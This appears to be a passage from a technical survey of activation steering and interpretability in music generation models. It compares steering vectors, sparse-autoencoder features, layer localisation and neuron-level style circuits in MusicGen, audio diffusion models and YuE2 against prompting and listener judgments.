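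Feedback is easier in written music because software can read every pitch and duration directly. MusicGen would need a detector that works during generation, as SMITIN's probes do.

### Steering with features found by a sparse autoencoder

For all the MusicGen directions so far, researchers first chose a property. In *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) instead trained SAEs on MusicGen's activations to find which properties the model represents. They used about 160,000 music clips and trained 40 SAEs, four for each of five layers in both the small and the large model.

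They then discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the validation tracks. This left 4,697 features, all but 170 of them from the large model. Half came from a single SAE on layer 2. An SAE on a middle layer of the large model had 65,536 features, of which 412 remained. Features from different SAEs sometimes matched the same property, such as distorted rock, so the number of distinct properties is smaller than 4,697.

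To label a feature, Singh and colleagues took the ten clips that activated it most. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash generated possible descriptions of what the clips had in common, and a set of music classifiers produced candidate tags for genre, mood and instruments. CLAP then scored how well each label fit the clips. They also labelled some examples by hand. One feature responded to taiko drums and another to baroque harpsichord. Others responded to sounds without an established name, such as a single note held by any one instrument.

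Eighty people checked the automatic labels, each hearing three clips for each of ten features. They chose the best label from a list and rated their confidence that it fit. Their average confidence was 3.96 out of 5 for labels from the classifiers and 3.19 for labels from Gemini. Participants could choose only among labels suggested for that feature, so broad labels that fit almost any clip could also have received high ratings. Including labels from unrelated features would have tested whether people could tell which labels belonged to the feature they were hearing.

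For steering, Singh and colleagues gave the large model the prompt "Simple melody" and changed its activations to

x + α · β · d,

where d is the feature's direction and β is its highest activation on the example clips. They used α = 1, so the added vector was as strong as the feature had ever been on those clips. They counted steering as successful if CLAP judged the result more similar to the feature's ten example clips than an unsteered version was.

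| Layer | SAE with 100 active features | SAE with 32 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 96 of 408 (23.5%) | 44 of 149 (29.5%) |
| 36 | 46 of 131 (35.1%) | 39 of 135 (28.9%) |
| 46 | 27 of 177 (15.3%) | 16 of 71 (22.5%) |

Steering succeeded for 268 of the 1,071 features, or 25%. Changes unrelated to the example clips should have increased similarity about half the time. At this strength, steering usually moved the music away from its target, perhaps because such a large change damaged the sound. Weaker steering might have succeeded more often.

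The researchers then gave ten listeners an example of a feature and three generated clips: one unsteered, one steered with the feature, and one steered by the same amount in a random direction. Listeners matched the example to the feature-steered clip in 66 of 100 trials, and to each of the other two clips in 17. This is good evidence that some features have a specific, audible effect.

However, all the trials used the 50 features that CLAP ranked as most steerable, fewer than 5% of those tested. Some may have ranked highly because one generated clip happened to resemble the examples. If the listeners heard those same clips, the selection favoured the features over the random directions. Generating new clips for the 50 features would remove this advantage.

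### Prompts, random directions and listeners

None of the five MusicGen steering studies combined a prompt baseline, random directions and a listening test.

| Study | Prompt asking for the same property | Random directions | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMITIN | Yes | No | Yes |
| Facchiano and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Panda and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | No | 12, without a prompt-only condition |
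| Singh and colleagues | No | Yes, for 50 features | 10 for steering, 80 for labels |

Prompting is hard to beat for properties that people often mention when they describe music. MusicGen probably saw many descriptions with words like "drums" or "slow" in training, but few that named a single note. This may be why SMITIN needed its higher strength to beat a prompt when generating from text, while MusicRFM matched the prompt for notes at only half its highest strength. The most interesting SAE features are those without a common name, because a user could hardly ask for them in words.

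Steering has a clearer advantage over prompts for removing an instrument. When MusicGen continued a recording, a text prompt of "no" followed by the instrument's name worked 16.9% of the time on average, hardly more than the 16.0% without instruction. SMITIN raised this to 43.1% with a negative α. Macocco and colleagues found the same advantage in language models.

### Properties that can be read but not steered

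SMITIN's success at removing instruments varied widely around its average. It removed guitar 79.9% of the time and piano 78.4%, but drums only 9.1% and bass 5.1%. The rate for bass was lower than the 16.2% without steering. Yet the probes had recognised drums and bass more accurately than guitar and piano. Even when a probe can accurately detect an instrument from MusicGen's activations, steering the activations in the opposite direction may not remove it.

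The results for music theory are similar. The table shows how accurately Zhao and colleagues could identify each property in SynTheory clips, using their own classifier and a linear probe.

| Property | Their classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Note | 85.0% | 76.1% |
| Interval | 97.5% | 61.8% |
| Chord type | 98.4% | 83.4% |
| Scale | 95.6% | 15.8% |
| Chord progression | 94.3% | 72.5% |
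| Time signature | 90.0% | 72.9% |

Notes were the hardest property for the classifier to identify but by far the easiest to steer. The linear probe identified scales barely better than chance, so the model seems to encode them in a form that no single direction captures. Steering can only add a single direction, which probably explains why scales were harder to steer than notes. This doesn't explain chord types, which the linear probe identified more accurately than notes.

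Timing may explain the poor results for chord progressions and time signatures. A constant vector pushes the same way throughout. That suits a note, which can sound at any moment, but a progression needs different chords at different times. Zhao and colleagues also point out that averaging activations over a clip discards the order of events. The classifiers may also contribute, because they were trained on synthetic clips and could miss a chord or metre in MusicGen's more complex output.

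The success with notes suggests another way to control harmony. A C major chord consists of C, E and G, so researchers could add the directions for those three notes, then switch to another set when the chord changes. Zhao and colleagues crossfaded pairs of notes but did not report building chords this way. They also found that MusicGen followed prompts less closely when they steered several properties at once, which would probably be the main obstacle.

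## Steering diffusion models that generate music

MusicGen generates music one time step after another, much as a language model generates text. Diffusion models start from noise and refine a whole clip at once, and steering works on them too, so it does not depend on predicting a next token. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) steered three diffusion models with mean-difference vectors. In each model, two or three layers accounted for most of the text prompt's effect, and steering only those layers usually gave better control than steering all of them. The advantage for mood was very small in ACE-Step, one of the three. Prompting worked about as well as steering for adding a property, but less well for removing one.

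### The denoising loop

An autoencoder first compresses a recording into continuous latents, one vector per time frame. In *Stable Audio 3* (2026), each frame covers 4,096 samples of 44.1 kHz audio, so 30 seconds of music becomes about 320 vectors. During training, the software mixes this clean sequence x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε,

where āₜ sets how much of the music remains at step t. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To generate music, it starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this for dozens of steps. Flow-matching models learn a direction from noise toward music instead, but generate in a similar loop.

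Cross-attention passes information from the prompt to the audio frames, whereas in Whisper it passes information from the audio to the text positions. In the music models, the queries come from the residual stream at each frame, and the keys K and values V come from the encoded prompt. Self-attention layers let the frames exchange information both forward and backward in time.

### Giving one layer a different prompt

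The keys K and values V depend only on the prompt, so patching them in one layer amounts to giving that layer a different prompt from the rest. Staniszewski and colleagues took captions from MusicCaps, a collection of described music clips, and had GPT-4 change one property. For example, "soft female vocal singing" became "soft male vocal singing". They used up to 256 pairs of captions per concept and eight random seeds for each. The impact of a layer l on a concept is

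[ s(only l) − s(none) ] / [ s(all) − s(none) ],

where s is the similarity between the generated clip and the concept's name, and the brackets give the layers that receive the prompt containing the concept. The researchers measured similarity with CLAP for vocal gender and with MuQ, a model trained specifically on music, for the other concepts.

AudioLDM2 uses a U-Net, a network that shrinks its representation and then expands it again, while Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step use transformers. AudioLDM2 and Stable Audio Open predict noise, and ACE-Step uses flow matching. ACE-Step, introduced in *ACE-Step* (2025), also accepts lyrics.

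| Model | Cross-attention layers | Located layers, with average impact |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 64 | 45 (0.33), 46 (0.15), 51 (0.36) |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12 (0.22), 13 (0.51), 14 (0.12) |
| ACE-Step | 24 | 7 (0.29), 8 (0.49) |

The same few layers mattered for instruments, genres, tempo, mood and vocal gender. In ACE-Step, 34 pairs per concept were enough to find the same two layers in all 200 random subsamples, which took about 33 GPU hours. The boundary between layers that matter and layers that don't is less clear in Stable Audio Open, where lowering the threshold for average impact from 0.10 to 0.05 adds layers 5, 6 and 19.

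This is causal evidence about where the prompt takes effect. It does not show where a model represents tempo after processing the prompt, because the researchers did not patch the self-attention layers, MLPs or residual stream.

### One vector for each denoising step

To build a steering vector, Staniszewski and colleagues ran pairs of prompts such as "fast song, a jazz piece" and "slow song, a jazz piece". They averaged each cross-attention output over time and took the difference of means, as in ordinary contrastive activation addition (CAA), but did this separately for every layer and denoising step. With two layers and 30 steps, ACE-Step needs 60 vectors per concept. Like MusicGen, ACE-Step runs both with and without the prompt at each step. Steering both runs gave no clear improvement over steering only the run with the prompt.

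Steering may not need a separate vector for each step. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that, in image generators, computing a vector at the first step and reusing it throughout worked as well as computing separate vectors for each step. Repeating that comparison on ACE-Step would be easy.

The vector changes between denoising steps but is the same at every moment of the music, so it is no better suited to chord progressions than a constant vector in MusicGen. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) describes a probe that could help with harmony because it estimates which of the twelve pitch classes are present in each frame of Stable Audio Open's latents, even when the latents are noisy.

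Staniszewski and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each of the two layers they had located in ACE-Step. They chose features that were active for prompts with the concept and inactive for the opposite prompts, then added up the features' directions to make a steering vector. They added this vector to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors, which complicated the results on Whisper, had no direct effect. The best number of features varied widely. For piano it was 5 in layer 7 and 20 in layer 8, while for mood it was 500 in layer 7 and 10 in layer 8. Those 500 are about a tenth of all the features in that SAE, so they hardly give an interpretable account of mood.

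### Located layers, all layers and the rest

A strong steering vector can make music faster by turning it into a different piece. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore measured how much the target concept increased for a given amount of change to the clip. They increased the steering strength and plotted similarity to the concept against how well the original clip was preserved. The control score is the area under this curve up to a fixed limit. The table gives the score for CAA, first with MuQ and then with CLAP. Higher scores are better, but they are best compared within a model.

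| Model and concept | Located layers | All layers | All but the located layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2: piano | 0.930 / 0.390 | 0.331 / 0.175 | 0.099 / 0.099 |
| AudioLDM2: tempo | 0.300 / 0.067 | 0.236 / 0.008 | 0.201 / −0.007 |
| AudioLDM2: mood | 0.089 / 0.152 | −0.066 / −0.005 | −0.130 / −0.073 |
| AudioLDM2: female vocal | 0.304 / 0.337 | 0.095 / 0.107 | −0.045 / −0.061 |
| Stable Audio Open: piano | 0.742 / 0.220 | 0.792 / 0.228 | 0.383 / 0.094 |
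| Stable Audio Open: tempo | 0.323 / 0.216 | 0.268 / 0.108 | 0.183 / 0.031 |
| Stable Audio Open: mood | 0.119 / 0.246 | 0.074 / 0.241 | 0.034 / 0.163 |
| Stable Audio Open: female vocal | 0.153 / 0.097 | 0.106 / 0.122 | 0.030 / 0.087 |
| ACE-Step: piano | 0.141 / 0.061 | 0.060 / 0.026 | −0.008 / −0.010 |
| ACE-Step: tempo | 0.111 / 0.023 | 0.095 / 0.022 | 0.059 / 0.018 |
| ACE-Step: mood | 0.049 / 0.046 | 0.043 / 0.049 | 0.036 / 0.044 |
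| ACE-Step: female vocal | 0.029 / 0.116 | 0.020 / 0.104 | −0.002 / 0.058 |

The located layers clearly matter for piano in ACE-Step and for everything except tempo in AudioLDM2. The evidence for mood in ACE-Step is much weaker, because leaving out the two located layers hardly changed the score. In Stable Audio Open, steering all layers worked slightly better than steering only the located ones for piano, and better for female vocals as measured by CLAP. None of the three choices steers just two other layers, so where steering the located layers beats steering all of them, part of the advantage could come from changing fewer layers.

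Steering only the located layers also made the effect grow more evenly with steering strength in two of the models. Averaged over the four concepts, the unevenness measured with MuQ fell from 0.144 to 0.109 in AudioLDM2 and from 0.069 to 0.043 in ACE-Step, but rose slightly in Stable Audio Open, from 0.123 to 0.134.

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, includes results that the control score leaves out. It reports the total change in similarity between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering of ACE-Step. Each cell below gives the result for the located layers, all layers, and all but the located layers, in that order. CLAP measures similarity for vocal gender, and MuQ measures it for the rest. An automatic rater scored production quality from 1 to 10 and gave unsteered music 7.40.

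| Concept | Effect on the concept | Distance from the unsteered clip | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 0.190 / 0.174 / −0.016 | 2.19 / 2.71 / 2.52 | 7.30 / 7.29 / 7.28 |
| Vocal gender | 0.174 / 0.244 / 0.145 | 2.53 / 3.33 / 2.98 | 7.31 / 7.13 / 7.08 |
| Tempo | 0.158 / 0.195 / 0.056 | 2.63 / 3.07 / 2.61 | 7.23 / 7.17 / 7.25 |
| Mood | 0.078 / 0.080 / 0.020 | 2.43 / 3.07 / 2.71 | 7.30 / 7.08 / 7.11 |

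Steering all layers had a larger effect on vocal gender and tempo, but it also changed the music more. The paper's claim that control "collapses" without the located layers is true for piano but not for vocal gender, where steering the other 22 layers had most of the effect of steering the located two. The differences in quality are small. In the later version of the paper, which limited steering to milder strengths, average quality over nine concepts was practically the same whether CAA was applied to all layers or only to the located ones.

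### Comparison with prompts

The later version also compares steering with simpler methods on ACE-Step. One method switches partway through denoising to a prompt that names the concept, and switching earlier gives a stronger effect. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) adds the difference between the model's predictions for two opposite prompts, without changing the activations. Concept Sliders trains a small LoRA adapter for each concept. The table shows control scores averaged over nine concepts, with the MuQ score first and the CLAP score second. "Away" means removing an instrument or moving toward the opposite property, such as slow instead of fast.

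| Method | Toward the concept | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the prompt | 0.142 / 0.077 | 0.026 / 0.020 |
| FreeSliders | 0.103 / 0.057 | 0.054 / 0.041 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.114 / 0.077 | 0.058 / 0.057 |
| CAA, all layers | 0.101 / 0.048 | 0.049 / 0.045 |
| CAA, located layers | 0.142 / 0.074 | 0.067 / 0.056 |
| SAE, located layers | 0.161 / 0.080 | 0.076 / 0.060 |

CAA in the located layers was no better than a prompt at adding a concept. It did better only at steering away from one, which matches what SMITIN found for removing instruments in MusicGen. The comparison may have been unfair to the prompt for piano and violin, because the opposite prompts listed for them merely leave the instrument out. Without those two concepts, CAA still scored about twice as high as the prompt when steering away (0.066 against 0.030 with MuQ). CAA scored low on some changes, including rap to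 singing (0.020) and acoustic to electric guitar (0.027).

The prompt comparison also supports the localisation result. When Staniszewski and colleagues gave the new prompt only to layers 7 and 8, it kept about four fifths of its average control score, so those two layers account for most of the prompt's effect.

In a listening study of piano, vocal gender and tempo, people rated from 1 to 5 how seamlessly the music took on the concept. The study collected 1,279 rated samples in 32 sessions. For methods restricted to the located layers, listeners who rated their own musical skill at 3 or more out of 5 gave CAA 3.40, SAE steering 3.17, prompt switching 2.80 and FreeSliders 2.71. Less skilled listeners gave them 3.23, 3.27, 3.20 and 3.38, in the same order. Only the more skilled group clearly preferred steering, and restricting the prompt to two layers had weakened its effect.

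### Layers where concepts are readable

Researchers could choose layers with less computation by looking for those where a concept is easy to detect. Staniszewski and colleagues tested AUSteer, a method of this kind that selects the individual activation values that differ most consistently between opposite prompts. For piano, only 2.4% of the selected values were in layers 7 and 8, while 59.2% were in layer 22. Yet restricting the method to layers 7 and 8 raised its control score from 0.049 to 0.102, so a layer where piano is easy to detect is not necessarily a good place to add it. For tempo and guitar type, the unrestricted version did better.

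Such traces are widespread in AudioLDM2's attention maps. In *Melodia*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the cross-attention weights for words such as "piano", "jazz" and "sad". At the six layers they report, accuracy for individual words was usually above 70%, even with up to 16 classes. According to the patching results, causal influence in the same model is much more concentrated.

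In *Mood Vectors in Audio Diffusion*, Camporese found a similar spread in Stable Audio 3, using 50 pairs of happy and sad prompts. Probes on the residual stream classified mood better than chance in every layer, with the highest accuracy, 88.3%, at layer 11 of 24. Camporese then added mean-difference vectors to the five layers with the best probes. The rank correlation between steering strength and CLAP's mood score averaged 0.713 over ten genres, ranging from 0.95 for jazz to 0.30 for techno. Steering toward sadness also made the music slower and sparser, and at the highest strength some clips sounded as if the piece were ending. The vector therefore mixes mood with energy, which may also help explain the weak results for mood in ACE-Step. Camporese did not run a listening test or compare these layers with layers chosen by patching.

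*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers* seems to contradict the localisation. It reports that in Stable Audio Open, directions from linear probes had the strongest effect in early layers, not in layers 12 to 14. The two results could both be correct, because a vector added early can influence every later layer, whereas patching a cross-attention layer tests only what that layer takes from the prompt. The paper also measured its main effect with probes, and a separate audio-language model confirmed the removal of concepts more clearly than their addition. Adding the same vector at each depth and scoring the music with MuQ would help settle the question.

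Lyrics may also take effect in other layers. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave ACE-Step 1.5, a newer version, the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists without naming the artists. Probes identified the artist most accurately from the first layers of the diffusion model. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 14% in the last layers, while guessing would give 1%. This was a probing study, so it does not show which layers make the music resemble an artist's.

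### Repetition without a next token

Mean-difference vectors and activation patching carry over to diffusion models with few changes. The induction circuit does not carry over, because a diffusion model revises a draft of the whole clip at every step instead of predicting the next token.

Diffusion models still have to produce music that repeats, and self-attention is the most likely mechanism. Yang and colleagues used self-attention maps from a drum recording to generate violin music in AudioLDM2, and the violin kept the drums' beat. They replaced the maps in only some layers because replacing them in every layer also preserved some of the drums' timbre. Self-attention therefore helps determine when sounds occur, and perhaps when they repeat.

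In a music diffusion model, a head that supports repetition might attend from each frame of a chorus to the same point in an earlier or later chorus, making the two more alike as the model removes noise. The usual prefix-matching score would not detect this head, because it measures attention to the item after a match, not to the match itself. Researchers could measure attention between corresponding frames of a repeated passage at each denoising step, then block that attention and check whether the repeats become less alike.

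## Musical style in YuE2: a fixed direction against a traced circuit

Most of the steering experiments so far added a vector without identifying which components normally produce the effect. *Music Circuit*, by Yu, Ma and Xia, compares this approach, contrastive activation addition (CAA), with changing only selected neurons and attention heads in the song generator YuE2. As measured by CLAP, changing the selected components produced the requested style in 133 of 150 songs, compared with 118 for CAA and 113 for a written style prompt. CAA did worse mainly because many of its songs failed to end. A fixed vector computed with better weights largely avoided that problem, so tracing the components adds less than the main comparison suggests.

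### From lyrics to sound in three stages

YuE2 receives lyrics and a short description of the style, called the style tag. It then works in three stages.

1. **Score.** The model writes a melody in ABC notation, starting with a header that gives the metre, tempo and key.
2. **Music tokens.** It writes 25 tokens per second, which describe the music in more detail than the score does.
3. **Acoustic rendering.** Flow matching turns noise into continuous latents, and a decoder converts these into stereo sound.

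A single transformer with 28 layers and about 3.6 billion parameters does all of this. *YuE2* (2026), which introduced the model, reports that it was trained from random weights on about 346,000 hours of music. Any mechanism for style therefore comes from training on music, not from an earlier text model.

The finished sound follows the musical score closely, so changing the score is an effective way to change the song. On a scale where 1 means identical, the melody in a recording matched its own score at 0.95 and another score for the same prompt and lyrics at only 0.22.

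### Where the style tag takes effect

Yu, Ma and Xia had a language model write 128 four-line lyrics, and YuE2 generated pop, metal, funk, blues and country versions of each. They kept the 69 lyrics for which all five versions passed checks by CLAP and by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. They used 54 of these to find the style directions and the other 15 for testing.

To see which stage creates the style, they gave or withheld the tag in each stage separately, in all eight combinations. They measured style as CLAP's score for the target style minus its highest score for any other. Each stage's contribution is its Shapley value, a weighted average of what the tag adds there:

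contribution = ⅓g(neither) + ⅙g(one) + ⅙g(other) + ⅓g(both),

where the brackets show which of the two remaining stages also have the tag. The score stage accounted for 76% of the total effect, the music tokens for 23%, and acoustic rendering for almost none. This calculation leaves out pop, which YuE2 usually produces without a tag.

The results varied widely by style. When only the score stage had the tag, CLAP recognised the target style in 39 of 54 country songs, 34 blues songs and 33 metal songs, but only 9 funk songs. Funk seems to depend more on sounds that the score does not specify.

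Metre, tempo and mode (major or minor) were enough to identify the style of 77% of the songs, compared with 20% by guessing. All 69 metal songs were in minor keys, 51 of them in D♯ minor. A "metal" direction in YuE2 may therefore be partly a direction for D♯ minor, which the model often uses for metal although the genre doesn't require it.

### Style directions at different positions

Yu, Ma and Xia next looked for style directions at several points in the score. At each point, they subtracted the mean activation of a lyric's five versions from each version's activation, which removed what the versions share. They then averaged the remainders for each style over all lyrics to get one direction per style. They also selected the neurons and heads that wrote most strongly along each direction.

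Classifiers trained and tested at the same position identified style better than chance in 79 of 80 cases. But a classifier trained at the start of the score was right only 21.5% of the time at token 256, where guessing would give 20%. The style directions at tokens 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 were nearly at right angles, except for the last two, which had a cosine similarity of 0.57. Different positions also shared few neurons, and they shared no more heads than chance would predict. In the music tokens, the directions were much more alike after the first position.

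The researchers conclude that style is a "dynamic representation across tokens", but two features of their comparison could exaggerate the changes between tokens. First, they report results for layer 28, the last layer, just before the model converts the residual stream into a next-token prediction. A direction that favours a certain key in the header would differ there from one that favours short notes in the melody, even if both depended on the same style signal in earlier layers. Second, each style version had its own score, so token 32 could be part of a header in one version and a note in another.

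The comparison for vocal gender was cleaner, with identical scores and music tokens for male and female vocals, and it averaged over layers 8 to 28. After the first music token, the directions at different positions had cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.93. This finding does not contradict the style result because it concerns a different property in a different stage. Repeating the style comparison in the middle layers, with the same score for all five tags, would show how much of the change is real.

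A fixed direction can work well for a musical property narrower than style, such as key. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) steered the symbolic model Aria toward another key and got the strongest effect by adding the same direction at every position. A key affects notes throughout a passage, whereas a style may require a certain metre in the header and a certain rhythm later.

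### Weighting positions by the tag's effect

To combine the positions, Yu, Ma and Xia gave YuE2 the same score twice, once with the style tag and once without. At each position p, they recorded the change in component activations, Δa(p), and how much the tag changed the prediction of the next token. The measure of that second change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p) = Σ P(x | tag) · log [ P(x | tag) / P(x | no tag) ],

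where the sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is zero if the tag makes no difference. The combined change for one lyric is

δ = Σ KL(p) · Δa(p) / Σ KL(p),

which they then average over lyrics. The following invented example has three positions and two neurons.

| Position | KL | Weight | Change in neuron A | Change in neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the header | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 | 0 |
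| Bar line | 0.1 | 0.05 | −3 | 1 |
| Note | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 4 |
| KL-weighted average | – | – | 2.25 | 0.65 |
| Plain average | – | – | 0 | 1.67 |

The tag hardly affects what follows the bar line, yet in the plain average the bar line cancels neuron A's contribution to the choice of key. The weighted average keeps that contribution. Weighting also matters in real scores, where the 5% of positions with the highest KL accounted for 59% of the total KL on average.

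δ is one fixed set of changes per style, although the researchers call the result a "dynamic circuit". The software adds δ at every step of the score with constant strength, whereas MusicRFM uses time schedules. The positions affect only how the researchers compute δ.

### Choosing neurons and heads

Each neuron j adds a multiple of a fixed vector wⱼ to the residual stream. Yu, Ma and Xia scored it by

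cⱼ = δⱼ · (wⱼ · u),

where u is the KL-weighted style direction in the residual stream, scaled to unit length. A positive score means that changing the neuron by δⱼ pushes the stream toward the style. They scored heads in a similar way and kept the top 392 neurons and 168 heads for each style. These are only 0.23% of the neurons, but more than a third of the 448 heads. During the score stage, they added 0.5δ to the selected components. In the music-token stage, they changed another 560 components, using a plain average over the first 128 tokens.

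The approach comes from research on emotion in text. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjusted selected components in a small Llama model, and its replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering and 98.96% for prompting. The researchers took their emotion directions from only the last token of the input.

Ablation supports a causal role for the selected neurons in YuE2. With the style tag present, setting them to zero changed the model's predictions about 80% as much as removing the tag did, while disabling random neurons had almost no effect. The evidence for the heads is less clear, because disabling random heads also changed the predictions substantially. When the researchers ran the model without a tag and added the style changes to its heads, using 14 to 28 heads worked better than using more, so the full set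 of 168 may be larger than necessary.

Unlike the chord circuit, which was a set of connections, the style circuit is a list of components, so it does not show how information from the style tag reaches the selected neurons. The scoring rule also considers only each neuron's direct output. About a quarter of the selected neurons are in the last layer, but pushing a whole layer toward the style changed the final representation most in roughly layers 3 to 12.

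### Results from 150 songs

The test combined 15 lyrics, five styles and two pairs of random seeds. A song succeeded on the first measure if CLAP rated the target style above the other four, and on the second if Gemini picked the target style from six options without being told how the song was made. Truncated songs, those still unfinished when generation stopped, counted as failures on both measures.

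| Condition | Correct style, CLAP | Correct style, Gemini | Average length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style tag | 30 | 30 | 53 |
| Random circuit | 34 | 33 | 58 |
| Single-position circuit | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Plain-average circuit | 90 | 79 | 72 |
| Style prompt | 113 | 111 | 66 |
| CAA | 118 | 120 | 177 |
| KL-weighted circuit | 133 | 126 | 84 |

When pop was the target, CLAP classified 27 of the 30 songs as pop even without a tag. Across the other four styles, it detected the target style in 3 of 120 songs without a tag, 84 with the prompt, 92 with CAA and 103 with the circuit. The random circuit changed the same number of components by the same overall amount, so the effect depends on which components change.

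CAA did slightly better than the prompt under both judges, but the researchers used it only in the score stage. In the music-token stage, they changed the selected components, as they did for the circuit. They did not report a version with CAA in both stages, so it is unclear how well a purely residual-stream method would work.

The circuit's lead over the prompt was statistically significant under CLAP (p = 0.004) and Gemini (p = 0.04). Its lead over CAA was significant only under CLAP (p = 0.03, compared with 0.45 under Gemini). These tests treat paired results from the same lyric or seed as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. For example, without a tag, 12 of the 14 scores from one seed pair were in C major, whatever the lyrics.

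The circuit seems to hold a style longer than the prompt does. In the first 30 seconds, CLAP detected the right style in 122 songs with the circuit and 123 with the prompt. In the middle 20 seconds, the counts were 126 with the circuit and 93 with the prompt. The circuit acts at every generation step, which may keep the influence of a prompt's opening choices from fading.

### How much the circuit adds to a fixed vector

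CAA produced 23 truncated songs and the circuit produced 4. Among the finished songs, the style was right in 93% of CAA's and 91% of the circuit's according to CLAP, and in 94% and 86%, respectively, according to Gemini. CAA may have finished the easier songs more often, so these rates do not prove that it controls style better, but they are also not evidence that the circuit expresses style more reliably in finished songs.

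A smaller test on 70 songs helps separate the effect of the weighting from that of the selected components. It included the KL-weighted direction as an ordinary steering vector, added to the residual stream as in CAA.

| Method | Correct style, CLAP | Correct style, Gemini | Truncated songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style prompt | 56 | 54 | 0 |
| CAA | 52 | 54 | 12 |
| KL-weighted vector | 60 | 50 | 1 |
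| KL-weighted change to all neurons and heads | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| KL-weighted circuit | 65 | 58 | 0 |

The KL-weighted vector nearly eliminated truncation without component tracing. Restricting the change to selected components then added five correct songs under CLAP and eight under Gemini. This gain is useful, but Yu, Ma and Xia do not report a significance test for it. They also chose the layer and strength separately for CAA and the KL-weighted vector, so the weighting may not fully explain the difference in truncation.

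The KL-weighted circuit's advantage over the plain-average circuit, 133 songs to 90, also has more than one possible cause. The plain average used only the first 128 tokens of the score, while the KL-weighted average used all of them. Averaging changes that partly cancel also gives a smaller δ, and the researchers multiplied both circuits' δ by the same strength. The plain-average scores stayed closer to the unsteered ones, as expected if the push was weaker. A fairer test would increase the plain-average circuit's strength until both methods changed the score equally.

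However, increasing the strength can damage the output. In a trial on four lyrics, doubling the KL-weighted circuit's strength from 0.5 to 1 reduced the number of completed songs from 16 of 16 to 13. At a strength of 2, every score had a corrupted header.

Averaging does not help with every property. For vocal gender, a circuit built from the first music token shifted CLAP's gender score by 0.024 in the intended direction, while one built from the plain average of 128 tokens shifted it by 0.010. A written prompt shifted it by 0.045. The researchers did not try KL weighting for gender.

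### Changes in key and instrumentation

The circuit reproduced some of the style prompt's effects on the score, but not all. The prompt put 93% of metal scores in D♯ minor and all blues scores in G minor. The circuit changed keys less consistently. Half of its metal scores were in C♯ minor, and about 40% of its funk and blues scores kept the key that YuE2 chose without a tag. None of its blues scores were in 6/8, while many of the prompt's were.

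The circuit's effect on instruments was closer to the prompt's. CLAP rated how well each song matched descriptions of 13 instruments, with the song without a tag as the baseline. Metal gained distorted guitar and heavy drums, and country gained pedal steel guitar and banjo. Across the 13 instruments, the circuit's changes to the ratings correlated with the prompt's at 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the style. The score doesn't specify instruments, so they must emerge in the later stages, where the separate music-token circuit also acts.

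When steered toward another style, YuE2 keeps only a piece's lyrics, although Yu, Ma and Xia describe this as transferring the piece into that style. The new melody is no closer to the unsteered one than a melody generated with different random seeds. Keeping the melody would require steering with a fixed score, which they leave to future work.

### Automatic judges and human listeners

CLAP and Gemini also helped build the dataset. This may have favoured the prompt in the final comparison, because the test included only lyrics for which prompted songs in all five styles had already passed both judges. But the researchers recorded CLAP's results while choosing the circuit's strength, so CLAP was not an independent judge of the circuit either.

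CLAP is also a rough measure of musical detail. *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) swapped properties between two instruments in captions, for example by changing which instrument was distorted. Four models of this kind, including CLAP, scored the correct caption higher only 43% to 52% of the time on average, which is about chance. Such models can recognise distortion and a guitar without reliably identifying whether the guitar is the distorted instrument. *Human-CLAP* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.28 between CLAP scores and human ratings for generated sounds. Choosing between five broad styles is easier than matching a detailed caption, so the instrument results need more caution than the style results.

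In a preliminary test, eleven listeners heard 20-second clips of each lyric made without a tag, with the prompt and with the circuit, and rated how well each clip fit the target style from 1 to 5. For styles other than pop, the ratings averaged 1.70 without a tag, 3.79 with the prompt and 3.63 with the circuit. The listeners clearly heard the circuit's effect, but their ratings did not distinguish it from the prompt's. They picked the prompted clip as the closest match in 27 of 43 comparisons and the circuit's clip in 14, a difference just short of statistical significance.

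Listeners also rated funk differently from the automatic judges. CLAP detected funk in 25 songs made with the circuit and 13 made with the prompt, but listeners rated the prompted clips higher, at 4.09 against 3.18. There were only about a dozen funk comparisons, and listeners first heard examples made with prompts, which could have favoured prompting. The test did not include CAA, so nobody has checked by ear whether the circuit is better than ordinary steering.

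### Composer vectors in symbolic music

In *Composer Vector* (2026), Jiang, Yao and colleagues tested fixed style directions in two models that write ABC notation, ChatMusician and NotaGen. For each of 11 composers, they gave the model real pieces with a prompt naming the composer. They averaged one layer's activations at the last token of each piece to get a vector s. During generation, they added αs to the activation in that layer and rescaled the result to the activation's original length. They did not steer at format tokens such as bar lines, to avoid damaging the notation.

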